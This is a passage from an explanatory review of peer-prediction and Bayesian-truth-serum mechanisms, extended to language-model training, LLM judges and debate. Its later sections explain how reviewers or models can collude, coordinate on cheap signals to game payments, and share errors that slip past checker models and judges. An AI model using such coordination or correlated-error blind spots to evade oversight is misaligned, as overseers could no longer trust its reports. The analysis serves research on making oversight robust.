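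from the probabilities that both see a warning (0.058), that neither does (0.738), and that only a particular one of them does (0.102).

If an agent distorts its reports, the new determinant is the old one times the determinant of the distortion matrix. This factor lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 or −1 only when the agent reports honestly or just relabels its answers. It is 0.5 for a reviewer who hides half of the warnings and zero for one who always gives the same answer.

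The mechanism needs at least 2C questions with C possible answers each. The supervisor divides them into two groups of at least C. For each group, the supervisor makes a table M whose entry in row a and column b counts the questions on which the agent reported a and the colleague reported b. Then

payment = det M₁ × det M₂,

added up over all colleagues. Multiplying the two groups gives an unbiased estimate of the squared determinant, up to a constant factor.

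With yes-or-no questions, four programs are enough. In a group of two programs, the determinant is 1 if both reviewers flag the same program and pass the other, −1 if each flags only the program the other passes, and 0 if either reviewer gives both programs the same report. Honest reviewers average 0.065 per group, so their average payment is 0.065², or about 0.0042. The actual payment is 1 or −1 about 1.1% of the time and zero otherwise. Larger groups would make the payment less erratic.

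The supervisor does not need to know anything about the signals, and agents can disagree about how common flaws are. But the agents must agree that the questions are alike and independent before anyone looks at them. The dominance result also assumes that each agent uses the same strategy for every question.

This last assumption is doubtful when people see a whole batch before answering. For example, a conference reviewer may avoid rejecting every paper in the pile, as Frongillo (2026) notes in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*. He proves that honesty is still a best response for an agent who can choose all the answers together, provided that the others treat each question alike. Honesty is therefore still a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer a dominant strategy and may not be the best-paid outcome. Suppose two agents always see the same signal, and both signals are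 equally common. Over four questions, honesty pays 1/4 on average, but the agents earn 1 every time if they both ignore what they see and answer "warning, clean, warning, clean".

The temptation is greater for the program reviewers, who would earn 1 instead of 0.0042. Shuffling the programs separately for each reviewer would break this pattern, because the two sequences would no longer line up, but reviewers could still coordinate on some visible feature of the programs.

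### One question and three agents

A supervisor may have just one question, with nothing similar to compare it to. Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism from 2023, which Lehmann covers in his review, handles this case with three agents. A *source* and a *target* each report a signal. An *expert* forecasts the target's report twice, before and after learning what the source said. The supervisor scores the expert with the logarithmic rule and pays the source for the improvement:

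source's payment = ln(probability the expert gave to the target's actual report, after) − ln(the same probability, before).

If the source, target and expert are all program reviewers, a source who saw a warning expects to gain 0.07 points by reporting it and lose 0.09 by hiding it. A source who always writes "clean" gives the expert no information, so the expert's forecast doesn't change and the reward is zero. An honest source's average reward is the mutual information between the source's and target's signals, given what the expert already knows. A companion version rewards the target instead.

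Here the expert supplies the knowledge of the signal structure that the supervisor lacks. The agents still need a common prior, and the expert must be able to turn that prior into good forecasts. Honesty is a strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium and gives a higher payoff than every other equilibrium, except those in which agents report honestly but with the signal labels swapped.

### What each mechanism requires

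| Mechanism | What the supervisor must know | What agents must share | Minimum size | Sense of "truthful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | The full signal model | The same model | 2 agents (3 to balance the budget), 1 question | Strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium, though constant answers can pay more |
| Dasgupta–Ghosh | That signals are positively related | A signal model, for questions that look alike | 2 agents, 3 yes-or-no questions | Strongly truthful |
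| Correlated agreement | Which pairs of answers are positively related | A signal model, for questions that look alike | 2 agents, 3 questions | Informed truthful |
| Mutual information | Nothing about the signals | The belief that questions are alike | 2 agents, unlimited questions | Dominant strategy, tied with relabelling |
| Determinant | Nothing about the signals | The belief that questions are alike | 2 agents, 2C questions | Dominant strategy if everyone treats each question alike, tied with relabelling |
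| Source, target and expert | Nothing about the signals | A common prior | 3 agents, 1 question | Strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium, best-paid except for relabelling |

The sizes are the minimums the theorems require and are little help in judging how reliable a single payment is. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a form of correlated agreement that needs only two questions.

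The requirement that questions look alike is easy to violate. If half of the programs come from a team known for careless work, reviewers can tell those programs from the rest without inspecting them, and their reports may agree for that reason alone. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) extends multi-question mechanisms to several types of question with different signal distributions, so the supervisor could treat that team's programs as a separate type. But this works only for differences the supervisor knows about.

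### Rankings and preference data

Many reviewers know much more than they are asked to report. Someone who compares two chatbot responses may notice a dozen things about each, but the developer usually asks only which one they prefer. However, most guarantees for the mechanisms above assume that agents report their whole signal. Frongillo notes, for example, that the determinant mechanism generally stops being truthful if signals are continuous and agents have to round them to a few possible answers.

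*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a very simple payment works for rankings. Each annotator ranks the same items. For every pair of items, an annotator earns 1 point for each colleague who put the pair in the same order and loses 1 point for each who didn't. This is a version of *Kendall's tau*, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are.

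This rule also rewards simple agreement, which failed for the program reviewers because "clean" was the likelier report before anyone looked. Here the items are interchangeable at the start, so neither is the likelier report. Suppose each annotator picks the better of two responses 70% of the time. One who prefers response A expects a colleague to prefer it too with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If agreement earns a point and disagreement loses one, reporting the preference honestly earns 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 points on average, and reporting the opposite loses 0.16.

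The theorem requires that no item is expected in advance to be better than another, that annotators treat items differently only because of their quality, and that the order an annotator perceives between two items is more likely to be the true order than the reverse, whatever they think of the other items. Several standard statistical models of ranking meet these conditions, and annotators can differ in accuracy.

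The first condition could fail for real preference data. Suppose annotators know that A came from a stronger model, which writes the better response 90% of the time. An annotator who prefers B would then expect a colleague to prefer B only 38% of the time. Rewarding agreement would again discourage the annotator from reporting the surprising preference, so developers should hide the source of each response from annotators.

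When the conditions hold and the other annotators are honest, honesty is *stochastically dominant*, which means that for any score an annotator might want to reach, honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching it as any lie. This covers risk-averse annotators and people who only want to score high enough to be rehired. Under the other mechanisms in this section, honesty generally maximizes only the average payment. If annotators see different subsets of the items, the guarantee still holds if the supervisor scores each annotator against a single randomly chosen colleague on the items they both saw. It can fail if the supervisor adds up scores from several colleagues.

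This is still a Bayes-Nash guarantee, since it assumes that the colleagues are honest. If all annotators submit the same fixed ranking, such as the order in which the responses appear on the screen, they agree perfectly and earn the maximum. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the responses separately for each annotator and rephrasing them so that nobody can identify them by wording. If annotators then have no common way to label the items, they earn the most either by all being honest or by all reversing their true rankings. The developer could probably detect the reversal with a single comparison whose answer is already known.

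Shuffling doesn't help if annotators can coordinate on a feature of the items themselves. The paper's example is peer reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions.

The researchers simulated 25 annotators ranking 30 items, and honest annotators' scores were distributed as the theorem predicts. They also computed payments for real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where taste differs and the theorem's conditions may not hold. The real rankings mostly earned more than random ones, but they didn't dominate at every score. Randomly swapping neighbouring items in one person's ranking lowered that person's average payment, and more so with more swaps. These people had already given their rankings, so the experiment tests whether the payment tracks the quality of a ranking, but not whether offering it would make anyone more careful or honest.

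## The Bayesian truth serum

In peer prediction, knowledge of how signals relate comes from the supervisor, a batch of similar questions or an expert. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004, gets it from the agents themselves. Each reviewer answers two questions about a program:

1. Did you see a warning sign?
2. What share of the other reviewers will say that they did?

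The payment has two parts. The *information score* rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than the group forecast:

information score = ln(share of agents who gave this answer / average forecast of that share).

The average is a geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the forecasts. The *prediction score* rewards an accurate forecast. If x_k is the share of agents who gave answer k and y_k is the agent's forecast of that share, then

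prediction score = Σ x_k × ln(y_k / x_k).

The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. It works like the logarithmic scoring rule, with the group's answers as the outcome, so agents do best by forecasting what they really expect. The total payment is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where the supervisor chooses α > 0.

### Why an honest answer looks surprisingly common

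A reviewer who saw a warning expects 36% of colleagues to have seen one too. Those colleagues will also forecast 36%, but the 64% who saw nothing will forecast only 12%, so the average forecast (the geometric mean) should be about 18%. The reviewer therefore expects "warning" to be more common than the group predicts, even though it will be a minority answer. "Clean" looks like a bad choice because the reviewer expects 64% of colleagues to write it, which is less than the expected average forecast of 78%.

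A reviewer who saw nothing does better to answer "clean", because they expect 88% of reviewers to give that answer and the average forecast of that share to be about 85%. In both cases, the reviewer's own signal is evidence that the signal is common, and colleagues who saw something else don't have that evidence.

With many honest reviewers, the scores are:

| | Flawed program | Sound program |
|---|---|---|
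| Share who write "warning" | 70% | 10% |
| Geometric mean forecast of that share | 26% | 14% |
| Information score for "warning" | 0.99 | −0.30 |
| Information score for "clean" | −0.85 | 0.06 |

A reviewer who saw a warning puts the chance of a flaw at 0.4375. Writing "warning" has an expected information score of

0.4375 × 0.99 + 0.5625 × (−0.30) ≈ 0.26,

and writing "clean" has one of

0.4375 × (−0.85) + 0.5625 × 0.06 ≈ −0.34.

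A reviewer who saw nothing expects 0.02 for "clean" and −0.26 for "warning".

Prelec proved that honest answers and forecasts are a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in a large enough group. The theorem assumes that the agents have a common prior, that their signals are independent given the true state, and that different signals lead to different forecasts. Agents must also be risk-neutral, and each must expect the others to be honest.

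The supervisor doesn't need to know the prior. If every reviewer thought only 1% of programs were flawed, their forecasts would be lower and the scores would adjust. But suppose one reviewer believes 1% and knows the others believe 10%. After seeing a warning, this reviewer expects a score of −0.22 for reporting "warning" and about zero for reporting "clean", and so reports "clean".

A supervisor could check for such disagreements, because reviewers who share a prior should give forecasts that are consistent with each other. For example, the two forecasts of 36% and 12% imply that reviewers expect warnings 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.64) ≈ 16% of the time overall. Lehmann found no study that reports making this check, and notes that people in public datasets often have very different priors.

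The truth serum makes always writing "clean" much less attractive than the original peer prediction method does. If everyone writes "clean" and forecasts that everyone will, the information score is ln(1/1) = 0, whereas honest reviewers average 0.06. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) proves that, in a large group, no shared rule for turning signals into answers earns a higher average information score than honesty. If everyone swaps the two labels, they earn the same average score as honest reviewers.

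If α = 1, the payments always add up to zero, so honest reviewers average zero and gain nothing as a group over those who always write "clean". With α = 1/2, honest reviewers would average about 0.03 each. In a large group, an individual's best answer and forecast are the same for any positive α.

### Making it work for three agents

In a small group, the serum can reward lying. Prelec's formula for finite groups leaves out the reviewer being scored and one colleague, then adds one imaginary report of each kind so that no share is zero. With three reviewers, that leaves one real report and two imaginary ones, so the share of "warning" is 1/3 or 2/3. The remaining colleague's forecast is 12% or 36%, so "warning" looks surprisingly common whether or not that colleague saw one. A reviewer who saw nothing earns 0.96 on average in each such comparison by writing "warning", and −0.32 by answering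 honestly.

In this example, both kinds of reviewer do better by being honest only once there are about 19 reviewers. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2014), a corrected version of a 2012 paper, Witkowski and Parkes point out that this threshold depends on the prior, which the supervisor doesn't know. They also note that an agent can lose an unlimited amount by forecasting 0% or 100%.

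Their *robust* version works for three or more agents and asks the same two questions:

1. For each reviewer, the supervisor picks two colleagues, a reference and a peer.
2. The supervisor takes the reference's forecast f and shifts it by δ, the smaller of f and 1 − f. It goes up if the reviewer wrote "warning" and down if the reviewer wrote "clean".
3. The supervisor scores the shifted forecast against the peer's answer, using a quadratic rule.
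4. The supervisor scores the reviewer's own forecast in the same way and adds the two scores.

The rule is the Brier rule with 1 point added to each payment. The expected payment falls with the square of the distance between the forecast and what the reviewer would believe if they also knew the reference's signal. So the reviewer wants the shifted forecast to be as close to that belief as possible.

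| Reference's signal | Reference's forecast | Shifted forecast after "warning" | Shifted forecast after "clean" | Belief of a reviewer who saw a warning | Belief of a reviewer who saw nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 36% | 73% | 0% | 61% | 22% |
| No warning | 12% | 24% | 0% | 22% | 11% |

In each row, the honest answer moves the forecast closer to the reviewer's belief. This holds in general because the reference's forecast doesn't take the reviewer's signal into account, so it is too low if the reviewer saw a warning and too high otherwise. The upward and downward shifts are the same size, so the one in the right direction always brings the forecast closer. In this example, lying lowers the reviewer's score by 0.16 points on average after a warning and by 0.03 after none.

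Witkowski and Parkes prove that honesty is a strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium of their mechanism for every group of at least three, and no payment is negative. But the mechanism handles only questions with two possible answers, and agents still need a common prior. A 2013 mechanism by Radanovic and Faltings allows more answers. Witkowski and Parkes also designed one that doesn't need a common prior, but it has to question agents both before and after they see their signal. That would be possible for product reviews but not for an opinion poll, since people already have their opinions before the poll begins.

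The robust version also brings back the lazy equilibrium. If everyone writes "clean" and forecasts that nobody will write "warning", each reviewer gets 2 points, the most the rule can award, while honest reviewers average about 1.74.

### When the majority is wrong

The serum rewards people for reporting their signals honestly, but most of those signals can be misleading. Suppose the reviewers get worse, so that only 40% notice a warning when a program is flawed, while 10% still see one when it is sound. Most reviewers of a flawed program will then honestly write "clean".

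Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose using the forecasts to choose an answer as well. Their *surprisingly popular* rule selects the answer that more people give than people predict. Here, reviewers who saw a warning forecast that 19% will write "warning", and the others forecast 12%. On a flawed program, the average forecast is

0.4 × 19% + 0.6 × 12% ≈ 15%.

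| | Flawed program | Sound program |
|---|---|---|
| Share who write "warning" | 40% | 10% |
| Average forecast of that share | 15% | 13% |
| Majority answer | "Clean" | "Clean" |
| Surprisingly popular answer | "Warning" | "Clean" |

The rule's answer differs from the majority's on the flawed program and matches it on the sound one. In this example, the rule is equivalent to checking whether the share of reviewers who saw a warning is above the overall rate of 13%. A supervisor with past data could calculate that rate directly, but the rule requires only the forecasts for a single question.

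The supervisor still has to ask reviewers what they saw rather than ask for a verdict. Even after a warning, these reviewers put the chance of a flaw at only 31%, so they would all answer "sound" and predict that the others would too, and no answer would be more common than predicted.

The rule also needs a large group. With ten reviewers, it flags any program that gets at least two warnings. This catches 95% of flawed programs, compared with 17% for a majority vote, but it also flags 26% of sound ones. Since sound programs are nine times as common, only about 29% of the flagged programs are flawed. With 100 reviewers, the rule still flags 12% of sound programs.

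The 2017 paper tested the rule on people, partly with a set of questions that asked, for each of the 50 US states, whether a given city was the capital. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. People who know that it is Harrisburg also expect most others to get it wrong. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that in most cases experts know what non-experts will think. Nearly everyone therefore predicts a large majority for "yes" on Philadelphia, and "no" gets more votes than predicted.

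The other tests used 80 trivia questions, 80 images of skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and estimates of art prices. According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors across all these areas than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average. The researchers chose some of the trivia questions because most people would get them wrong. This favours a rule designed to correct majorities, so the gain on ordinary questions could be smaller.

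The rule assumes that people have better evidence if they know something others don't. In the comments on *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?*, a 2017 post by Stuart_Armstrong, one reader asks how the rule would handle a question like "Does homeopathy cure cancer". Suppose 10% of people say yes and correctly forecast that 10% will, while everyone else forecasts 3%. The average forecast is below 4%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. This breaks the assumption of a common prior, because the majority has misjudged how many people hold the fringe belief. A supervisor who sees only the answers and forecasts can't tell such a group from a minority of experts.

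There is also less evidence for forecasts than for questions with known answers. In 2020, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues published three preregistered studies on predicting future events, including football games and the 2018 US midterm elections. According to Lehmann, their results were similar to those of an earlier study of American football, in which the predictions of people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were slightly worse than those of media experts. The earlier study first reported the opposite and was later corrected.

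### Did people respond to the payments?

Lehmann's review identifies a problem with most experiments on the truth serum. The formula is hard to explain, so researchers usually tell participants only that honest answers will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method*, because it works if people believe the statement, whatever formula the researchers use to pay them.

The method does seem to work. In a 2013 paper by Weaver and Prelec, participants said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. People often claim to know things they don't, and some participants received a small payment for every item they claimed to recognise, real or invented. This made people on a flat fee claim more invented items. Among people whom the researchers had told that the serum rewarded honesty, the effect almost disappeared. Another of their experiments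 asked how much of their earnings people would donate:

| Condition | Share of earnings donated or pledged |
|---|---|
| Real donation | 44% |
| Hypothetical donation | 77% |
| Hypothetical donation, with the honesty message | 47% |

John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the serum in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 research psychologists. They told one group that honest answers would increase a donation to a charity of their choice. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the control group. 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the control group. Nobody could check these answers, but it seems unlikely that many psychologists would confess falsely to help a charity, so the higher rates are probably closer to the truth. The results don't show whether the formula had any effect beyond that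 of telling people that honesty would increase the donation.

Frank and colleagues came closer to separating the two in large online experiments published in 2017. Participants flipped coins and rolled dice and reported the results, with extra pay for heads and high numbers. One group learned that an algorithm would score how truthful they were, and that the top third would receive a $0.50 bonus. A second group also saw their scores after each report. The message reduced lying, but seeing the scores added little. Lehmann doesn't think the task suits the mechanism, though. Everybody already knows how often a fair coin comes up heads, so participants learn nothing from their own flip about what others will report.

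Other studies found smaller effects. Barrage and Lee asked students to vote on donating to a public good, and 40% voted for a real donation while 81% voted for a hypothetical one. The message about the serum lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, which removed about a third of the bias. Warning students about the bias worked equally well. In a 2022 study by Baillon and colleagues, the message and payments made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language skills. When the researchers preselected an answer, people given the message were slightly less likely to keep it.

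The best evidence that people respond to the payments themselves comes from another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments. Participants saw their score after each question but received no statement about honesty, and they claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. Because this is only one experiment on one kind of question, the evidence for the payment formula is much weaker than the evidence for the statement about honesty.

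For a one-off survey, a supervisor may not care which of the two is responsible. But the message isn't always true, since honest answers earn the most only if the theorem's assumptions hold and other people are honest. Lehmann cites a 2019 study in which honest participants did not earn the most, and worries that people will stop trusting such messages if researchers overuse them. A developer who trains a language model can't rely on the message alone, because training reinforces whatever the formula rewards.

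### Tests on language models

Several recent papers apply these ideas to language models, either to combine answers or to train a model. Asking more often doesn't seem to reliably improve accuracy. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested ways of polling models on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer.

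Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, find that the surprisingly popular rule can do worse than a majority vote. They use many questions to calculate how often each model gives an answer when another model gives a particular one, and use these rates in place of forecasts from the models. In their example, two models are always right and two guess between two answers. When both guessers pick the wrong answer, the vote is tied. The rule chooses the wrong answer because each accurate model's vote was predictable from the other's, while the guessers' votes were not.

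Their remedy reverses the rule. It compares the votes with the forecast that would follow if each model had given a different answer, which favours answers from models that tend to agree with each other. In a simulation with two possible answers and four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular rule | 79.9% |
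| Majority vote | 85.1% |
| Inverse rule | 90.5% |
| Best single model | 90.3% |

The comparison puts the original rule at a disadvantage. Ai and colleagues shuffle the answer labels, so before anyone sees the question, every label is equally likely to be correct and to receive votes. They also assume that every model does at least as well as chance and that the models' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority has no systematic bias for the rule to correct. In the program example, the rule helps because warnings are rare, and shuffling the labels would erase that information.

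The inverse rule's gains on real questions were small. With four of the stronger models, it scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 89.3% for a majority vote. On the 13,886 questions where at least two of the models had chosen the same wrong answer, it scored 18.7% and the majority vote scored 17.2%. Weighting each model by its estimated accuracy raised accuracy on these questions to 24.8%, which is still poor.

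Mytsyk and colleagues used the serum to train models, to make them less likely to give in to a user's mistaken opinion. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement in which a user pushes a view. For each training question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would say "true". These responses served as the group for the serum's formula, so training did not require knowing the correct answers.

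The main experiment used SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that the user's statement changed fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the statement and fell by two percentage points without it. Rewarding correct answers directly worked about as well. Fine-tuning on examples with known answers reduced the share of changed answers to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation, so the serum makes sense mainly where developers don't have such answers.

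On the same test, three other models of similar size barely changed. A fourth improved, but the researchers had to use the correct answers to pick a version from partway through training, because later versions gave the same answer with and without the statement. In longer conversations with repeated pressure, all five models held their position for longer on average, and the increase was statistically significant for three of them. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

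It is also unclear why the training worked. The researchers changed the reward and trained SmolLM3 again:

| Reward | Change in the share of answers that flipped, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 |
| Information score only | +24 |
| Prediction score only | −14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 |

The second result fits the theory. If more responses give in to the user than were forecast, giving in counts as surprisingly common and earns a reward. The prediction score is supposed to prevent this by making the forecasts accurate. But that score doesn't depend on the response's own answer, except through the group's totals, so it should have little effect by itself. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the instructions, which described a reward for answers more common than expected, may be partly responsible. If so, the model may have responded partly to the description of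 the incentive, as people did in the survey experiments.

The robust version's failure is a problem for the theory too, because that version is the one with a guarantee for small groups. The researchers also tried the peer truth serum, which rewards matching a peer and gives a larger reward if the answer has been rare. It cut the changes by 15 points, so they conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers reduces giving in. They acknowledge that the robust version may instead have failed because its rewards are much noisier, since each depends on two other responses instead of all 64.

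In this experiment, each response's signal is a sample of the model's existing beliefs. All 64 responses share the model's misconceptions, so if the model is confidently wrong about a question, the honest answer is wrong and the serum gives no incentive to avoid it.

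## Shared errors and collusion

Payments that compare reports don't penalise a misconception that all the agents share, and they can even reward it. Suppose that a fifth of all programs, flawed and sound alike, contain an old-fashioned but harmless coding pattern, and every reviewer has learned to treat it as a warning sign. All of them still report honestly:

| | Independent mistakes only | With the shared misconception |
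|---|---|---|
| Average Dasgupta–Ghosh payment | 0.065 | 0.28 |
| Chance of a flaw if two reviewers report a warning | 84% | 24% |

The supervisor now pays four times as much for much worse evidence. The payment depends only on how much more reviewers agree on the same program than on different ones, and shared knowledge and a shared misconception both increase that difference.

### How often models make the same mistakes

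Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are independent, so agreement alone is weak evidence of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. In one set of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

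Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company has announced a connection.

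Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The expected agreement depends on the models' accuracy, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The researchers grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

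Those models are old by now, but newer results support the same conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. The usual estimate is that n equally correlated judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. These ten judges are therefore worth 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different providers.

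Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

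### Choosing a different checker

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a model accepts 10% of false claims and a checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both, so disagreement exposes 90% of the checker's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% get past both, and disagreement exposes only half of the checker's mistakes.

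The formula's two parts explain why pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors in a test of 15 open-weight models. The researchers tested the models partly with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a supervisor choosing a checker should probably consider its accuracy before its model family.

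Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing any answers. For example, an evaluator can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared errors. But the check misses errors that are consistent, as when both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". Training a model to be consistent therefore makes the check less useful without necessarily making the model more accurate.

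A detector trained on labelled examples was given pairs of one shared error and one correct agreement. On familiar data, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time. On datasets not in their training data, detectors did so only 64% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When both debaters are wrong

A shared error can keep a debate from starting. Suppose the prime-counting game is now played on the numbers from 1 to 128, which include 31 primes, and Alice and Bob are copies of a model that misclassifies 91 (7 × 13) as prime. Alice says there are 32 primes, which matches Bob's count, and every time she splits the range, he agrees with her count for each half. The judge could have tested 91 in a few seconds, but Bob has no reason to direct the debate to that number.

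If Alice alone had made the mistake, Bob would have followed it down to 91 and won. If Bob alone had made it, he would have challenged Alice's correct count and lost. Debate can therefore correct a mistake that only one side makes, which is a reason to use debaters that differ, even though the theory calls for them to be equally strong. Random challenges help a little. A Bob who always picks a half at random, as in Li and colleagues' protocol, reaches 91 on average once in 128 debates, even if he suspects nothing.

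A judge can also share the mistakes of the models it grades. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, less accurate models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had got wrong. The second error is the worrying one for supervisors whose models know more than their judges.

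Goel and colleagues found that judges also favoured similar models when grading free-text answers. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Neither study tested debates, in which an opponent might have pointed out the mistake if it didn't share it.

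### Cheap signals

Reviewers can also agree by looking at something easier to check than the code. Suppose half the programs have file names beginning with A to M, and two reviewers write "warning" for those and "clean" for the rest, without opening any of them. Their reports on the same program always match, and their reports on two different programs match half the time. The Dasgupta–Ghosh payment is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per question, compared with 0.065 for honest review.

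The same trick works on its successors:

| Mechanism | Both review honestly | Both go by file name |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta–Ghosh | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | 0.024 | 0.69 |
| Determinant, four programs | 0.0042 | 0.25 |

Basing reports on file names is an equilibrium, because a reviewer who inspects the code while the colleague uses file names earns zero on average. The supervisor might notice that half the reports are warnings when 16% would be normal, but the reviewers could avoid this by choosing a feature that 16% of programs have. They would still earn 0.27 under the first mechanism.

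This is consistent with the theorems that honesty is the best-paid strategy, because those theorems assume each agent has one signal per question and compare ways of reporting it. A file name is a second signal. Gao and colleagues (2016) argue that people nearly always have such signals. They prove that any mechanism that bases payments only on agents' reports, without knowing how the signals are distributed, is vulnerable in some setting.

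The proof considers two signals, either of which agents could report honestly in equilibrium. Payments depend only on the reports, not on which signal they came from. So if agents earn more by reporting one signal, there is a setting in which the supervisor wants the other. If they earn the same from both, honest reporting still isn't uniquely best. And if the useful signal takes effort to observe, while another with the same statistical pattern takes none, every agent is better off reporting the one that takes no effort.

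A comparison with trusted reports breaks the tie, because file names don't predict what a trusted reviewer will find. The program example shows how many fewer checks the supervisor needs when unchecked reports earn a flat fee instead of peer payments. For checks, the supervisor uses the Dasgupta–Ghosh formula with the trusted report in place of the colleague's. Suppose a point is worth $1,000, an inspection costs the reviewer $10 of effort, and the trusted reviewer is as skilled as the others.

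If unchecked programs earn a flat fee, reviewers who go by file name gain nothing from the checks, while honest reviewers gain about $65 per check, so checking 15% of programs is enough to cover their effort. If unchecked programs earn the peer payment instead, honest reviewers make about $55 per program after subtracting the cost of effort, while those who go by file name make $500 on every unchecked program. The supervisor would have to check at least 89% of programs before the group earned more by reviewing honestly.

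Gao and colleagues prove their result in favour of the flat fee for mechanisms from a dozen papers, under mild conditions. They also mention a compromise by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. Trusted graders check the top layer, and students in the layers below earn rewards based on comparison with their peers. If the checks at the top are strong enough, honesty is the only equilibrium, but each student has to know which layer they are in.

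Easily detected signals seem to be a serious problem for language models, which can all detect an answer's length, format and tone with very little computation. Models with similar training may also respond to these features in similar ways, even if nobody planned it.

### What a coalition can gain

Deliberate coordination works differently under each payment rule, and the program example shows how many people it takes.

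Under the original peer prediction method, reviewers can all write "clean" without communicating, because it is the obvious answer to settle on. This can start with only some of them. A reviewer who has seen a warning reports it only if the chance that the colleague will report one is above about 23%. That chance is 36% when colleagues are honest, but it falls below 23% if more than about 37% of colleagues always write "clean". The remaining reviewers then do best to write "clean" too.

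Multi-question payments make constant answers worthless, but the threshold for a low-effort signal is lower. If a share c of colleagues go by file name and the rest are honest, going by file name earns 0.5c and honesty earns 0.065(1 − c). Going by file name pays more once c exceeds about 12%, even before counting the saved effort. The reviewers must settle on the same feature and on which half gets the warnings, so they need to talk, share a habit, or learn from past reports.

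The Bayesian truth serum is harder to exploit. If everyone bases their answer on the file name and forecasts the result correctly, no answer is more common than predicted, and everyone scores zero. A group can score higher by lying in its forecasts. If everyone answers "clean" but forecasts that only 1% will, each reviewer earns ln(1 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6 for giving a surprisingly common answer and loses α times 4.6 for the inaccurate forecast. With α = 1/2, each reviewer scores 2.3, while honest reviewers average about 0.03.

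This isn't an equilibrium, because any member can keep the 4.6 and avoid the loss by forecasting correctly. The group needs a way to punish defectors, or a single owner. If only some reviewers join and nearly everybody writes "clean", the plan pays the members only if their share of all reviewers is larger than α. With α = 1 it never pays, so a supervisor worried about collusion has a reason to accept a payment that averages zero.

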